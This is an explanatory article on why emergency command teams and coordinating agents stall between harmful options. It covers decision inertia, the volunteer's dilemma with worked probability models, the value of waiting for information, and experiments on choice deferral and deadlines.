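# Why groups of people or AI agents fail to act when every option is bad

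## What it means for a group to stall between bad options

A group stalls when it must choose between harmful options, waiting also does harm, and its members don't act together effectively in time. Psychologists have studied this mainly among soldiers and the commanders of police, fire and ambulance services. Computer scientists meet a version of it when several programs must agree on one course of action. Power studied stalling in *Cognition in crisis*, a doctoral thesis on emergency command teams, because critics of emergency responses complained more often about failed actions than about poor decisions.

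### A toxic plume and two services

Suppose a plastics factory catches fire upwind of a housing estate, and the smoke will reach the first houses in about twenty minutes. The fire service knows the most about the smoke. The police control the roads and can send officers door to door. Together they can evacuate the residents, some of whom will probably travel through smoke, or tell everyone to stay indoors.

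Staying indoors gives some protection from a smoke plume because outdoor air enters a building slowly. Stewart-Evans (2020) explains in *Chemical Hazards and Poisons Report* that the concentration inside rises while the plume is overhead but stays below the concentration outside. The protection weakens the longer the plume stays, and once it has gone, the air indoors is dirtier than the air outside. Sheltering therefore requires residents to deliberately close the windows and switch off fans before the smoke arrives, then open everything up as soon as it has passed. People who happen to be at home with a window open are not sheltering, so a decision to keep residents indoors is different from no decision at all, even if the streets look the same.

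Evacuation avoids the smoke altogether if it finishes early enough, but it needs vehicles, staff and clear roads. FEMA, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, reduces the decision to two questions: whether a building will keep people's exposure below a harmful level, and whether they have time to leave before the plume arrives. Officials generally have to answer quickly and without all the facts.

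A fire at a plastics factory in Devon in 1999 allowed a rough comparison between evacuating and sheltering. The emergency services began to evacuate nearby residents, then stopped after reviewing the decision and advised everyone else to stay indoors. Kinra, Lewendon and colleagues (2005), in *Evacuation decisions in a chemical air pollution incident*, sent questionnaires to all 1,750 residents and analysed 1,096 replies. Of the evacuated respondents, 19.7% reported four or more symptoms, against 9.5% of those who sheltered. The gap had mostly closed after two weeks. The researchers had no direct measure of exposure and could not separate the effects of the smoke from the distress of leaving home. The median evacuation also came six hours into the fire, and evacuating people before the smoke reached them might have worked better.

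When a train crash released chlorine in Graniteville, South Carolina, in 2005, evacuation looked like the best option even though people would have to leave through the gas. According to Stewart-Evans, uncertainty over whether to shelter or evacuate, and over which routes were safe, delayed advice to residents. In the meantime, many people who had stayed inside suffered health effects.

Decisions of this kind are *least-worst choices*, in which the people choosing judge every option harmful and must pick the one that does least harm. *Choice and Consequence* (Shortland, Alison and colleagues, 2020), which draws on interviews with members of the US armed forces, points out that many options in such incidents are also irreversible once someone commits to them. One option can be easier to reverse than another. The services on the estate can order people to shelter and still evacuate them later,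 but they cannot undo the exposure of someone they have sent into the smoke. That is a reason to shelter first, though a weaker one the longer the fire burns.

While the group delays, smoke gets into houses where nobody has told the residents to close the windows, and the chance to evacuate through clear air disappears. Residents could have driven out at minute five, but by minute thirty they would have to walk through smoke. A group still weighing the original two options by then is considering at least one that no longer exists.

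### Four failures that look alike

Half an hour into the fire, a reporter on the estate finds residents in their homes or standing in the street, surrounded by smoke. At least four things could have gone wrong in the control room.

| Failure | What the two services did | What their messages would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody commits | Both went on discussing whether to evacuate | Repeated questions and assessments, no order |
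| The parties commit to different options | Police officers told people to leave while the fire service told them over the radio to shut their windows | Two conflicting orders |
| Each waits for another | The police wanted a report on the smoke before acting, and the fire service wanted a report on the roads | Two requests, each holding up the other |
| The group agrees but nobody carries the decision out | Both chose evacuation, and each assumed that the other had called the buses | A shared decision, and no call to the bus company |

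These stalls need different remedies. A deadline may end an open-ended discussion, but it won't help with the buses, because the services have already decided. If the services disagree, a deadline could make things worse by rushing each into its own choice. If each is waiting for the other's report, one needs permission to act without it.

Real incidents rarely fit a single row. Graniteville is close to a case of nobody committing. In Dalton, Georgia, in 2004, the fire department did decide to evacuate everyone within half a mile of a chemical leak, but the decision was carried out badly. The means of alerting residents promptly did not work, and responders went into the vapour without protective equipment. Stewart-Evans reports that 154 people needed decontamination and treatment. In Devon, neighbours ended up under opposite instructions because one response team changed its mind, though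 the result looked like a disagreement between two services.

Records of outcomes are not much help in telling such cases apart. Public Health England reviewed 126 log entries on chemical incidents and fires in England and Wales. In 20 of them nobody took protective action, although people had at least mentioned sheltering or evacuation in some of these. Those 20 could include both stalls and sound judgements that the danger was small.

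### What decision inertia is

One explanation of why nobody commits is *decision inertia*, continued deliberation that brings no new information and delays or prevents action. *Decision Inertia in Critical Incidents* describes a loop in which decision-makers assess the situation, generate options, evaluate them and go back to assessing until the opportunity to act has gone. They keep deliberating because they can see that doing nothing will also have consequences.

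*Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences*, by Power and Alison, reports interviews with 31 commanders from British police, fire and ambulance services, whose accounts fit this description. Each recalled a difficult decision that would have been very hard to reverse. They wanted to save life and to prevent harm, for instance to their own crews, and they went over what might go wrong if they acted and if they did not. All had served for at least 15 years, and they credited their experience and their sense of responsibility as commanders with getting them past the hesitation. The interviews are good evidence that experienced people deliberate in this way, but much weaker evidence about how often the deliberation ends in failure.

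*Decision avoidance* is putting off or refusing a choice without working on it. In *Decision inertia*, Alison, Power and colleagues (2015) distinguish it from inertia by effort, since someone who avoids a decision has chosen not to decide for now, while someone in a state of inertia is still thinking hard about it. For example, a police commander who leaves a decision about a smoke plume to the next shift is avoiding it, while one who is still trying to decide and asks for a fourth briefing on the same plume is in a state of inertia.

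People with *omission bias* judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting, so ten people hurt on an evacuation route count for more than ten people hurt at home. Someone with this bias may decide within seconds to leave everyone where they are. Researchers have looked for the same bias in language models. Anderson (2003), in *The Psychology of Doing Nothing*, counts omission bias as one of four forms of decision avoidance, whereas May, Palace and colleagues (2025), in *Virtue, choice, and storytelling*, treat inertia, avoidance and omission bias as three separate things. The separation is more useful for studying groups, since a biased judgement and an unfinished discussion need different remedies. Responders do not always lean towards inaction. Kinra and colleagues thought that far too many chemical incidents ended in evacuation, and suggested that first responders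 evacuate partly to play it safe.

Some waiting is sensible. The services should wait for a wind forecast if it is due in four minutes and could change their choice, and if the delay would do little harm. In Miamisburg, Ohio, in the 1980s, air monitoring results informed the decision to evacuate at least 12,000 people after a train derailment released white phosphorus. Stewart-Evans lists that evacuation among the successes. Waiting becomes inertia when no expected information could change the decision, or when the information will arrive too late to use.

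This is awkward to apply because the commander could not tell during the fire which questions were pointless, as an observer who knows how it ended can. Inertia is also hard to distinguish from related concepts in practice. Alison and colleagues suggest that commanders seem to follow a rule of thumb that doing nothing is safest when the solution is unclear, which sounds a good deal like omission bias.

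Some psychologists use "decision inertia" to mean something different. In *Inertia and Decision Making*, Alós-Ferrer, Hügelschäfer and Li (2016) use it for the tendency to repeat an earlier choice whatever its outcome. In one of their experiments, 45 students picked one of two urns, saw whether the ball drawn from it was a winning one, and picked again. The mix of balls made a loss a good reason to switch urns. The students got the second pick wrong about 22% of the time when they should have switched, and about 10% of the time when they should have stayed. The second pick took them about a second on average, so they were not stuck in deliberation. May and colleagues cite this work in their account of hesitation in emergencies as though it concerned the same thing, but it does not. "Perseveration", which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also use, would be a clearer label for the habit of repeating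 a choice.

### Teams of people and teams of programs

The police and the fire service each have their own commanders, training and aims. Together they form a *multiteam system*, a set of teams that have their own aims but must work together towards a shared one. The teams may rank their aims differently. Power and Alison note, for example, that ambulance services tend to put treating casualties first.

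A *superordinate goal* is one that all the parties share and none can reach alone. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif, whose 1962 definition Alison and colleagues adopt, added that it must be urgent and compelling for every group. "Keep the public safe" is too vague to help on the estate, because people could defend either option as serving it. "Get everyone east of the railway out before the smoke crosses it" is specific enough to act on, and it requires both the fire service's knowledge of the smoke and the police's control of the roads.

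The same problem can arise if two *language-model agents* replace the two services. In these programs, a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, chooses actions and exchanges messages. One agent reads the smoke sensors, the other controls the traffic signals, and they must send the residents a single instruction. Their designer has to write down much of what a control room leaves to custom, in a *protocol* that sets who speaks, who acts, in what order and when the group stops.

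*Consensus* means that all the agents hold the same decision. The two services that forgot the buses had consensus, because consensus doesn't require that the decision be good or that anyone carry it out. *Liveness* is the property that a group eventually reaches a decision. Liveness alone is not enough in an emergency, because the group may decide only after the smoke has arrived. In a *deadlock*, each agent waits for another and none can proceed, as with the report on the smoke and the report on the roads. Deadlocked agents may be completely silent, while a group in decision inertia may keep talking indefinitely.

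A *tie-break rule* is a rule that the parties or their designer set in advance to select one option when the reasons don't favour any. The classic illustration is Buridan's ass, a donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies between hay and water because it cannot choose. The rule "water first" would have saved it. Lancaster University's *Why dithering politicians are like donkeys* uses the donkey to explain decision inertia, but the comparison is limited because the donkey's options are good and exactly equal. In the same article, Nicola Power describes a choice with no tie, in which option A is bad, option B is worse and doing nothing is worst of all. If the services on the estate adopt the rule "no agreement by 2.15, then shelter", they will get a decision at 2.15 even if evacuation was the better option and one more minute would have made that clear.

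### Time limits, shared goals and the number of parties

Explanations of stalling often involve three conditions: no deadline, no clear common goal, and many parties. Alison and colleagues drew attention to these conditions with a simulated air crash. All three can easily occur together in a real emergency, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the stall.

A deadline makes people more likely to settle for an acceptable option, when they could otherwise keep looking for the best one. To show that time limits matter, a researcher would give similar groups the same problem with and without a deadline, then record whether they acted in time and how much harm followed. Speed alone proves little, because a group could meet every deadline by choosing at random, and time pressure makes people more likely to act but not always more accurate.

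A fair test of shared goals compares groups given a concrete common goal with groups given only their separate goals, where both have the same information and equally able leaders. Real incidents can mislead because these conditions vary. A capable commander may set a clear goal and also tend to check on the buses, and an easy problem may get a clear goal because it is easy.

Groups with more parties may be more likely to stall. Five parties need ten lines of communication to connect every pair, and ten need forty-five. Responsibility is also spread more thinly, so each party finds it easier to leave the decision to the others. But bigger incidents involve more organisations and are harder to begin with, so the difficulty of the problem could explain the stalls instead. A useful test would add parties while keeping the problem and the total information fixed. If stalls became more common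 even when the newcomers shared the group's aim, the number of parties would matter in itself. If stalls became more common only when the newcomers had different aims, the cause would be conflict between aims, and adding people who share the existing aim should do little harm.

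## A worked model of several agents, two bad options and a running clock

A small mathematical model lets us change the deadline, the shared goal or the number of agents one at a time. The agents can be people, services or programs. The model measures harm in points, and the values below are illustrations rather than estimates.

### Choosing the same option

Suppose sheltering and evacuating look equally bad, and each agent must issue an order without knowing the others' orders. Each of the n agents picks at random among m options. Whatever one agent picks, each of the others has a 1 in m chance of matching it, so they all match with probability m^(1−n). With two options, that is 0.5 for two agents, 0.0625 for five and about 0.0001 for fourteen.

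Trying again helps small groups far more than large ones. If the agents draw again every minute until they match, two agents need 2 minutes on average, five need 16, and fourteen need 8,192, or more than five and a half days. By the time the smoke arrives after twenty minutes, two agents will almost certainly have matched. The chance that five have matched is about 72%, and the chance that fourteen have is about one in 400.

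If the agents can see the results of the first draw, a sensible group would switch to the more popular option instead of drawing again at random. Five agents choosing between two options always produce a majority, so they would match on the second attempt. But an even-numbered group can tie. Fourteen agents split evenly about one time in five, and two agents do so half the time.

A tie-break rule that all the agents know, such as "shelter if the reasons balance", raises the probability of matching to 1 for any number of agents, without any messages. But if each agent has a 5% chance of never having read the plan, and picks at random in that case, then all of them shelter with probability 0.95 in a group of two, 0.88 in a group of five and 0.70 in a group of fourteen.

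### Leaving the call to someone else

Now suppose the agents have agreed to evacuate, and someone has to call the buses. Diekmann (1985) analysed such a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. An agent that acts loses c. If nobody acts, every agent loses b, which is more than c. One call is enough, and anyone who makes a further call loses c and achieves nothing. An agent would therefore make the call if it were alone, but in a group it would rather somebody else did.

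The game has n stable solutions in which exactly one agent acts, one solution for each agent. Identical agents who cannot talk have no way to agree on one of these. The solution in which they all behave alike is the *symmetric mixed equilibrium*, where every agent acts with the same probability and none could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

Let q be the probability that any one agent does not act. An agent who acts loses c for certain. An agent who does not act loses b only if the n−1 others also do nothing, so its expected loss is b × q^(n−1). Agents will randomise only if the two losses are equal, so q^(n−1) = c/b and q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that nobody acts is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

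If c is half of b, two agents each act with probability 0.5, and the chance that nobody acts is 0.25. With five agents, each acts with probability 0.16, and the chance that nobody acts is 0.42. With fourteen, the figures are 0.05 and 0.47. The chance that nobody acts never exceeds c/b, which is 0.5 here. A lone agent always acts, so the largest increase, from 0 to 0.25, comes when a second agent joins.

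The equilibrium is also wasteful. Each agent loses c on average, the same as if it had made the call itself, and Diekmann remarked on how little the players get. With b at 10 and c at 5, fourteen agents together lose 70 points on average. They would lose only 5 if exactly one of them called, so naming the caller in advance avoids nearly all of this loss.

### Do larger groups really fail more often?

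Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested the prediction in groups of 2 to 12 people, who played the game for money over 20 rounds. Individuals in larger groups were less likely to volunteer, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer, whereas the theory predicts they would be more likely to.

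Goeree and colleagues explain the result by adding noise to the equilibrium, so that people usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, especially when the payoffs are close. *Application*, an online chapter that reanalyses the same data, gives the payoffs and the volunteering rates fitted with this model. Acting cost 0.2 and a failure cost everyone 0.8, so c/b was 0.25. The chances that nobody acts in the table are calculated from the fitted rates, not taken from raw counts.

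| Group size | Each person acts, standard theory | Each person acts, fitted with noise | Nobody acts, standard theory | Nobody acts, fitted with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Noise pushes each person's chance of acting towards 50%, so people in pairs act a little less often than they would without it, and people in large groups a little more often. In a group of twelve, adding eight percentage points to each person's chance of acting cuts the chance of failure by about two-thirds.

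People in an emergency rarely get 20 rounds of practice. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people made the decision only once. If anyone volunteered, everyone in the group got €10, but volunteering cost €5 or €8. Among groups of three, 67% had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher cost, compared with predicted rates of 65% and 28%. The predicted rates for groups of fifteen were 52% and 21%, but all twelve of these groups had a volunteer, as did the four groups of 39 or about 100 people.

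The larger groups succeeded partly because several people did the same job. At the lower cost, 20% of people in groups of fifteen volunteered, or about three for a job that needed one. Extra calls to a bus company waste a little time, but if the job is to issue an order to residents, the volunteers may issue different orders.

### Adding the clock

In these experiments people decided once per round, but a commander who does not call the buses now can still call them in a minute. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, pointed out that when players can see each other's behaviour, they have to decide how long to wait, hoping someone else will act.

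Suppose each agent loses k points for every minute that nobody acts. An agent can act now and lose c points, or it can wait a minute and act then if nobody else has. If it waits, it loses nothing if another agent acts in the meantime and c + k points if none does. If there are n agents and each waits with probability q in any given minute, the two options are equally good when q^(n−1) = c/(c+k). With c at 10 and k at 2, the average delay before someone acts is 2.3 minutes for two agents, 3.9 for five and 4.6 for fourteen. If k rises to 10, the delays shrink to 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 minutes.

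If k is zero, nobody acts until the last moment. Babcock and colleagues tested something close to this case in an experiment that Kopányi-Peuker summarises. Groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited all of them, and there was no penalty for waiting. About 84% of the groups made the investment, around two-thirds of them at the very end. In a fire, harm builds up well before any deadline, so waiting that long would let much of it happen.

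*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) analysed a game in which a victim loses points until someone helps, and tested it on 80 people in Copenhagen. The victim lost one point every second for up to 20 seconds. There were one, two or four bystanders, any of whom could give up 4 points to stop the loss. When only one bystander could help, 60.7% chose to do so immediately. This fell to 17.9% with two bystanders and 11.1% with four. Even so, victims got help in 75% of cases with one bystander, 92.9% with two and 98.2% with four. They also got help slightly sooner in larger groups, although the difference in timing was not statistically significant.

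Campos-Mercade explains this by differences between people, and about 30% of participants never helped. If three people in ten never help and everyone else helps eventually, the victim gets nothing 30% of the time with one bystander, 9% with two and 0.8% with four. The actual failure rates were 25%, 7% and 2%. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports a similar pattern from an experiment on giving money. Individuals gave less often when others could give too, but recipients ended up better off.

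A larger group is not always safer. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) reviewed 80 earlier studies of helping and found that a group was more likely than a lone person to produce a helper in 48 of them and less likely in 32. Groups tended to do worse when the probability that a person would help if alone was above about 0.8. In the paper's own experiment, people who had been willing to help when alone became less likely to help once they knew that most of their group was willing too.

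Emergency commanders are probably above that 0.8, because acting is their job. If so, an extra commander would mostly give the others one more person to wait for, whereas an extra passer-by might be someone willing to act. Whether language-model agents behave like either group has to be measured separately, because copies of one model may not differ in willingness as people do.

### When waiting for information pays

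Hoping that another agent will make the call is a private reason to wait. It spares one agent the loss c, but the group bears that loss whichever agent makes the call. Information, by contrast, can make waiting worthwhile for the whole group. Let k now be the harm that each minute of delay does to the whole group, and let information worth g points arrive with probability p each minute. Waiting one more minute does harm k and brings an expected gain of pg, so it is worthwhile only while pg exceeds k.

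The value of g depends on whether the information could change the choice. Suppose evacuation does 70 points of harm however the plume behaves, while sheltering does 10 if the plume passes quickly and 130 if it lingers. At even odds, sheltering also averages 70. A forecast that showed how the plume would behave would let the services shelter people from a brief plume and evacuate them from a lingering one. Average harm would fall to 40, so g is 30. If p is 0.1 and k is 2, waiting another minute prevents 3 points of harm on average and adds 2, so the services should wait. If k is 4, they should act, because waiting would add more harm than it prevents.

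Waiting without a reply can also lower p. Suppose the services are not sure that the forecaster received their request. There is an even chance that she did, in which case the forecast arrives with probability 0.2 each minute. Otherwise it will never come. At first p is 0.1, as before. After four minutes without a reply, the chance that a forecast is on its way has dropped to 29%, which brings p down to 0.058 and pg down to 1.7. Since pg is now less than k, the services should stop waiting. A commander who kept assuming that p was 0.1 would wait indefinitely, because waiting another minute would always seem reasonable.

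This kind of waiting is valuable because the decision is irreversible. If the services could fully undo an evacuation, they could order one immediately and reverse it if the forecast went against it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made the argument about land. Preserved wilderness can still be developed later, but development can't be undone if the land turns out to have been worth more untouched. It can therefore be right to hold off even when development looks slightly better on present evidence. The OECD, which publishes guidance on cost-benefit analysis, describes *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, so a delay that brings no new information has none.

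The argument also assumes that the options will remain available after the delay. A wilderness left alone this year can usually still be developed next year, but an evacuation route may not stay open. Suppose the plume now has a three in four chance of lingering. Sheltering would do 100 points of harm on average and evacuation would still do 70, so the services would evacuate if they had to choose at once. A forecast due in exactly one minute would lower the average harm to 55, or 57 including the harm from the delay, so they should wait for it.

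If there is also an even chance that traffic will block the only road out during that minute, waiting causes an average of 79.5 points of harm, and the services should evacuate immediately. Once the road is blocked, residents have to shelter whatever the forecast, which causes an average of 100 points of harm. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the road is below about 29%.

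Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) draws the same contrast for regulation. Money spent complying with a rule is a sunk cost, which favours waiting. Preventing lasting environmental damage is a "sunk benefit", which favours acting early. Least-worst choices often involve both, and ten minutes of doing nothing can't be undone either, so the fact that an action is irreversible does not by itself settle whether to wait.

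### Two parties with different favourites

So far the agents have ranked the options the same way. Suppose instead that the police lose 8 points under option A and 12 under option B, while the fire service loses 12 under A and 8 under B. If they do nothing, each loses 15.

| Outcome | Police | Fire service | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option A | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Option B | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Inaction | 15 | 15 | 30 |

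Both services would rather accept the other's favourite than do nothing, but each may still hold out. The police lose 12 if they accept B now. If they insist on A, they lose 8 if the fire service gives way and 15 if it never does. Insisting has the lower expected loss if the police think the fire service has more than a 3 in 7 chance (about 43%) of giving way. At even odds they expect to lose 11.5 by insisting, slightly less than 12. The fire service can make the same calculation about the police, and if both insist as a result, each loses 15.

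If each service counts total harm instead, A and B each cause 20 units of harm and inaction causes 30. Neither service can gain by holding out, because the other option would be just as harmful. Both services would now accept either option, but if each picks one at random, they will match only half the time, so they need a tie-break rule as well as a shared goal.

A tie-break rule might be enough without the shared goal. If the services agree beforehand to toss a coin, each expects to lose 10, which is better than giving way. The loser has a reason to keep the agreement, since 12 is still less than 15. This stops working if the less favoured option is bad enough. If A cost 4 and 16, and B cost 16 and 4, the totals would be the same, but a service that counts only its own losses would rather do nothing than accept the other's favourite. It would back out after losing the toss, even with a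 deadline. The services would then need to care about the total, or someone would need the authority to overrule them.

### What the model leaves out

The buses needed only one caller, so extra parties were useful as spares. Many emergency tasks instead need every party to do its part, which makes each extra party another possible point of failure. If each party does its part with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all of them do so with probability 0.90 in a group of two, 0.77 in a group of five and 0.49 in a group of fourteen.

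The model's agents also care only about results, but *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) found that between 15% and 36% of participants preferred to be the one who helped, even when someone else would have done it. The share was highest when helping cost $1 rather than $4 and the experimenters announced the helpers' names to the room. Such people can rescue a group when one volunteer is enough, but not when nearly everyone has to take part. It is unclear how common they are, since no participant in Campos-Mercade's experiment with the clock always helped immediately.

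Other motives make inaction more likely. A commander who has omission bias, or who expects more blame for a bad order than for no order, has a higher c than the model's agents. If c increases from 0.5b to 0.8b, the theoretical chance that none of five agents acts rises from 0.42 to 0.76.

Real parties can also talk, which may quickly solve the matching problem or may use up the twenty minutes. Their estimates of how harmful each outcome would be are seldom as precise as the figures in the tables, and much of the argument in a control room may be about whether the options are equally bad.

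The model's largest omission is deliberation. In its terms, decision inertia means waiting after pg has fallen below k, which agents who follow the model never do. The model can show when another minute of thought is a mistake, but it would have to describe how people choose to explain why experienced people would keep making that mistake.

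## Experiments on people choosing alone between bad options

A person choosing alone has nobody to wait for or disagree with, so any delay must come from the choice itself or from how the person approaches it. Psychologists have mostly studied such delays in students and shoppers, and much less often in people who handle emergencies.

### Why people put off decisions

Anderson's *The Psychology of Doing Nothing* brings together research on four habits: omission bias, putting choices off (choice deferral), sticking with what one has (status quo bias) and turning down a decent offer after missing a better one (inaction inertia).

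Anderson traces all four to a mixture of calculation and emotion. People weigh what they might lose or gain by delaying. They also imagine how much they would regret a choice that went wrong, and whether others would blame them. This *anticipated regret* depends on things like whether they could reverse the choice, whether they would ever learn the outcome and how responsible they feel. A third factor is *selection difficulty*, or how hard it is to tell which option is better. A commander deciding whether to evacuate an estate has nearly all of these reasons to hesitate.

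If people avoid decisions to escape regret, avoiding them should reduce regret. *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret* (Han, Quadflieg and Ludwig, 2023) pooled 59 comparisons from 13 papers. People who avoided a decision reported 0.23 standard deviations less regret on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the status quo reduced regret by 0.45 standard deviations, while failing to act had no reliable effect. In a few comparisons where the same choice had already turned out badly, sticking with it greatly increased regret. No study of deferral met the criteria for inclusion, so the analysis doesn't cover the kind of avoidance seen when an emergency decision stalls. Anderson could still be right about why people put off choices, since they may wrongly expect to feel less regret if they do.

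The evidence that selection difficulty makes people defer choices has weakened. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, reported that people were more likely to defer when the options conflicted, for instance when each of two products was better in one respect. Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023), in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, reanalyzed the published data and ran 40 replications of this and similar experiments, with 26,703 participants in total. Their results cast doubt on whether greater conflict reliably makes people defer choices.

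People may also put off a decision simply because it is important. In seven experiments, Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (*Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, 2015) found that people deferred important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when deferring cost money and had no material benefit. The effect disappeared when one option was clearly better. In emergencies, decisions are important and seldom have a clearly better option, so this habit could do particular damage.

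### Does power make people avoid decisions?

In laboratory studies, people who feel powerful tend to decide faster and start pursuing their goals sooner. But studies of real commanders suggest that people in charge hesitate because they will have to answer for the outcome. Shortland, McCusker and colleagues (2023), in *Avoidant authority*, tested the two views on 234 US Army soldiers.

The soldiers worked through eight scenarios, five of them military, on a tablet. The task, called LUCIFER, plays each scenario as an audio recording with background noise. According to *Police Perfection*, which used the same task with police officers, the task's designers based the scenarios on interviews with soldiers and police. Twice in each scenario, the soldiers had to choose between an option that made progress towards the goal and an "avoidant" one that ruled out any action that might harm others. In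 each scenario, the researchers told them they were either a company commander or a battalion commander, the higher rank. Afterwards the soldiers rated how difficult the decisions were and, from 0 to 100, how powerful they had felt.

Assigned rank made no reliable difference to participants' choices. The odds of an avoidant choice were 1.13 times as high for battalion commanders in the non-military scenarios and about 1.05 times as high in the military ones, and chance could easily explain both differences.

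Soldiers who felt more powerful made more avoidant choices, but only in the military scenarios, and the effect was small. For a soldier otherwise equally likely to pick either option, feeling 20 points more powerful would raise the chance of an avoidant choice from 50% to about 53%. The researchers could assign rank but not the feeling of power, so something else may have influenced both the feeling and the choice. The higher rank significantly increased feelings of power in only four of the eight scenarios, and by less than nine points in each.

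The higher rank did make decisions feel harder. The estimated increase in the non-military scenarios was about a fifth of a standard deviation and barely statistically significant. The estimated increase in the military scenarios was roughly half as large, but the two estimates did not differ significantly.

Shortland and colleagues also report support for their hypothesis that power affects the speed of decisions, but their figures do not show this. Confident soldiers decided faster, but neither assigned rank nor felt power had a significant effect on decision time.

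The experiment could not show whether power makes people stall, because the soldiers could not defer the decision. An avoidant choice in this experiment is closer to omission bias than to decision inertia, since a soldier could make one without delaying.

In this experiment, differences between soldiers explained essentially none of the variation in whether they made avoidant choices, while differences between scenarios explained about 16%. A questionnaire on avoidant decision-making didn't predict the choices either. The task would therefore be of little help to an army that wanted to screen out avoidant officers. Between the first and second decision, avoidant choices became more common in military scenarios and less common in the others.

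### When two sacred values collide

Shortland and Alison (2019), in *Colliding sacred values*, proposed a different reason for stalling, based on interviews with soldiers who had seen combat in places such as Afghanistan and Iraq. A *sacred value* is one that a person treats as non-negotiable. A person who must choose between two equally sacred values finds both outcomes intolerable and keeps deliberating until it is too late. Committing is easier, even to a bad option, when only one sacred value is at stake.

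Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint and the driver ignores every warning. A soldier who holds it sacred both to protect comrades and never to shoot a civilian has no acceptable option. A soldier who holds only protecting comrades sacred will probably fire, but may kill an innocent driver, so a quick decision isn't necessarily a good one.

If people stall from selection difficulty, because two options are about equally bad, making one of them somewhat less harmful should help. But if they stall because both options violate a sacred value, as the theory holds, reducing the harm should make little difference until one option no longer violates such a value.

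There is still little evidence for the theory. The soldiers were recalling decisions whose outcomes they already knew. The reasoning could also be circular, because if researchers call a value sacred because it made someone stall, no stall can count against the theory. A fair test would measure people's values first, then give them choices involving one or two of their sacred values, and let them delay.

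In the doctoral thesis *Conflict*, Shortland (2017) gave soldiers, police officers and students simulated military and non-military scenarios, and identified two clusters of values, egocentric and empathetic, as especially important to how people make least-worst choices. The thesis provides some evidence on the theory, but it came out two years before the article that set the theory out, so it is not a later test. Krosch and Figner studied dilemmas that set a military ethic against a humanitarian one. People who decided analytically tended to follow the military ethic, and those who went by their feelings the humanitarian one. People who used conflicting ways of deciding found the choice harder and worried more afterwards. This fits the theory, but difficulty and worry are not the same as delay. The rank experiment came after the theory, but it measured power rather than sacred values, and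 the soldiers could not delay.

### Do deadlines help?

Studies of time pressure seem to contradict each other, partly because the term covers both having little time to think and having options that will soon expire. The first happens when a commander tells colleagues to decide within five minutes, and the second when smoke will block the only road out in five minutes.

In *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, Dhar and Nowlis (1999) found across five studies that time pressure made people less likely to defer a choice when the options shared their bad features and differed in their good ones. An example would be a choice between two damp flats, one with a garden and the other with a balcony. Time pressure did not reduce deferral when the options shared their good features and differed in their bad ones, as would be the case with two cheap flats, one beside a motorway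 and the other above a nightclub.

Dhar and Nowlis explain this by suggesting that people first work out which option they prefer, by comparing the features that differ, and then decide whether to take it. Under time pressure, people rely mainly on those differences in the second step too. A hurried person looking at the first pair of flats thinks about the garden and the balcony and overlooks the damp. With the second pair, they think about the motorway and the nightclub and overlook the low rent. When the researchers described the task purely as deciding whether to defer, time pressure no longer drew attention away from the shared features.

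In *The impact of the amount of available information on decision delay*, Nagpal, Khare and colleagues found that people were less keen to delay choosing between products when they learned about more features the products had in common, even though shared features cannot help anyone choose between them.

Berens and Funke (2020), in *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral*, studied options that will soon expire. They gave 312 people, nearly all students, eight versions of an everyday decision between two flats, internships, seminars or evening events. The deadline was either near (a day or a week away) or one to two months away. Participants could pick an option, decide later or refuse both. Across all versions, a near deadline cut deferral from 24% to 2%.

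The table shows what people did when both options were unattractive. In some versions, they didn't know one feature of each option, such as what the neighbours were like.

| Unattractive options | Deadline | Chose one | Deferred | Refused both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four decisions, one feature unknown | Distant | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| All four decisions, one feature unknown | Near | 81% | 2% | 16% |
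| All four decisions, all features known | Distant | 23% | 25% | 52% |
| All four decisions, all features known | Near | 47% | 3% | 49% |
| Flats only, all features known | Distant | 13% | 10% | 77% |
| Flats only, all features known | Near | 56% | 1% | 42% |
| Internships only, all features known | Distant | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Internships only, all features known | Near | 21% | 5% | 74% |

A near deadline almost eliminated deferral, but when participants knew every feature, about half of them still refused both options. They refused less often when a feature was unknown. In the versions with full information, that feature was another drawback that made the options worse, so the difference doesn't show that ignorance helps people commit.

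As the deadline approached, refusal of two bad flats fell from 77% to 42%, while refusal of two bad internships hardly changed. A student can usually manage without an internship, but one who has no flat a week before term may have nowhere to live. Emergency commanders are more like the student who needs a flat, because refusing both options leaves residents in the smoke. The comparison between flats and internships is only suggestive, because each decision had 78 participants and the researchers did not set out to vary how serious the consequences of refusing were.

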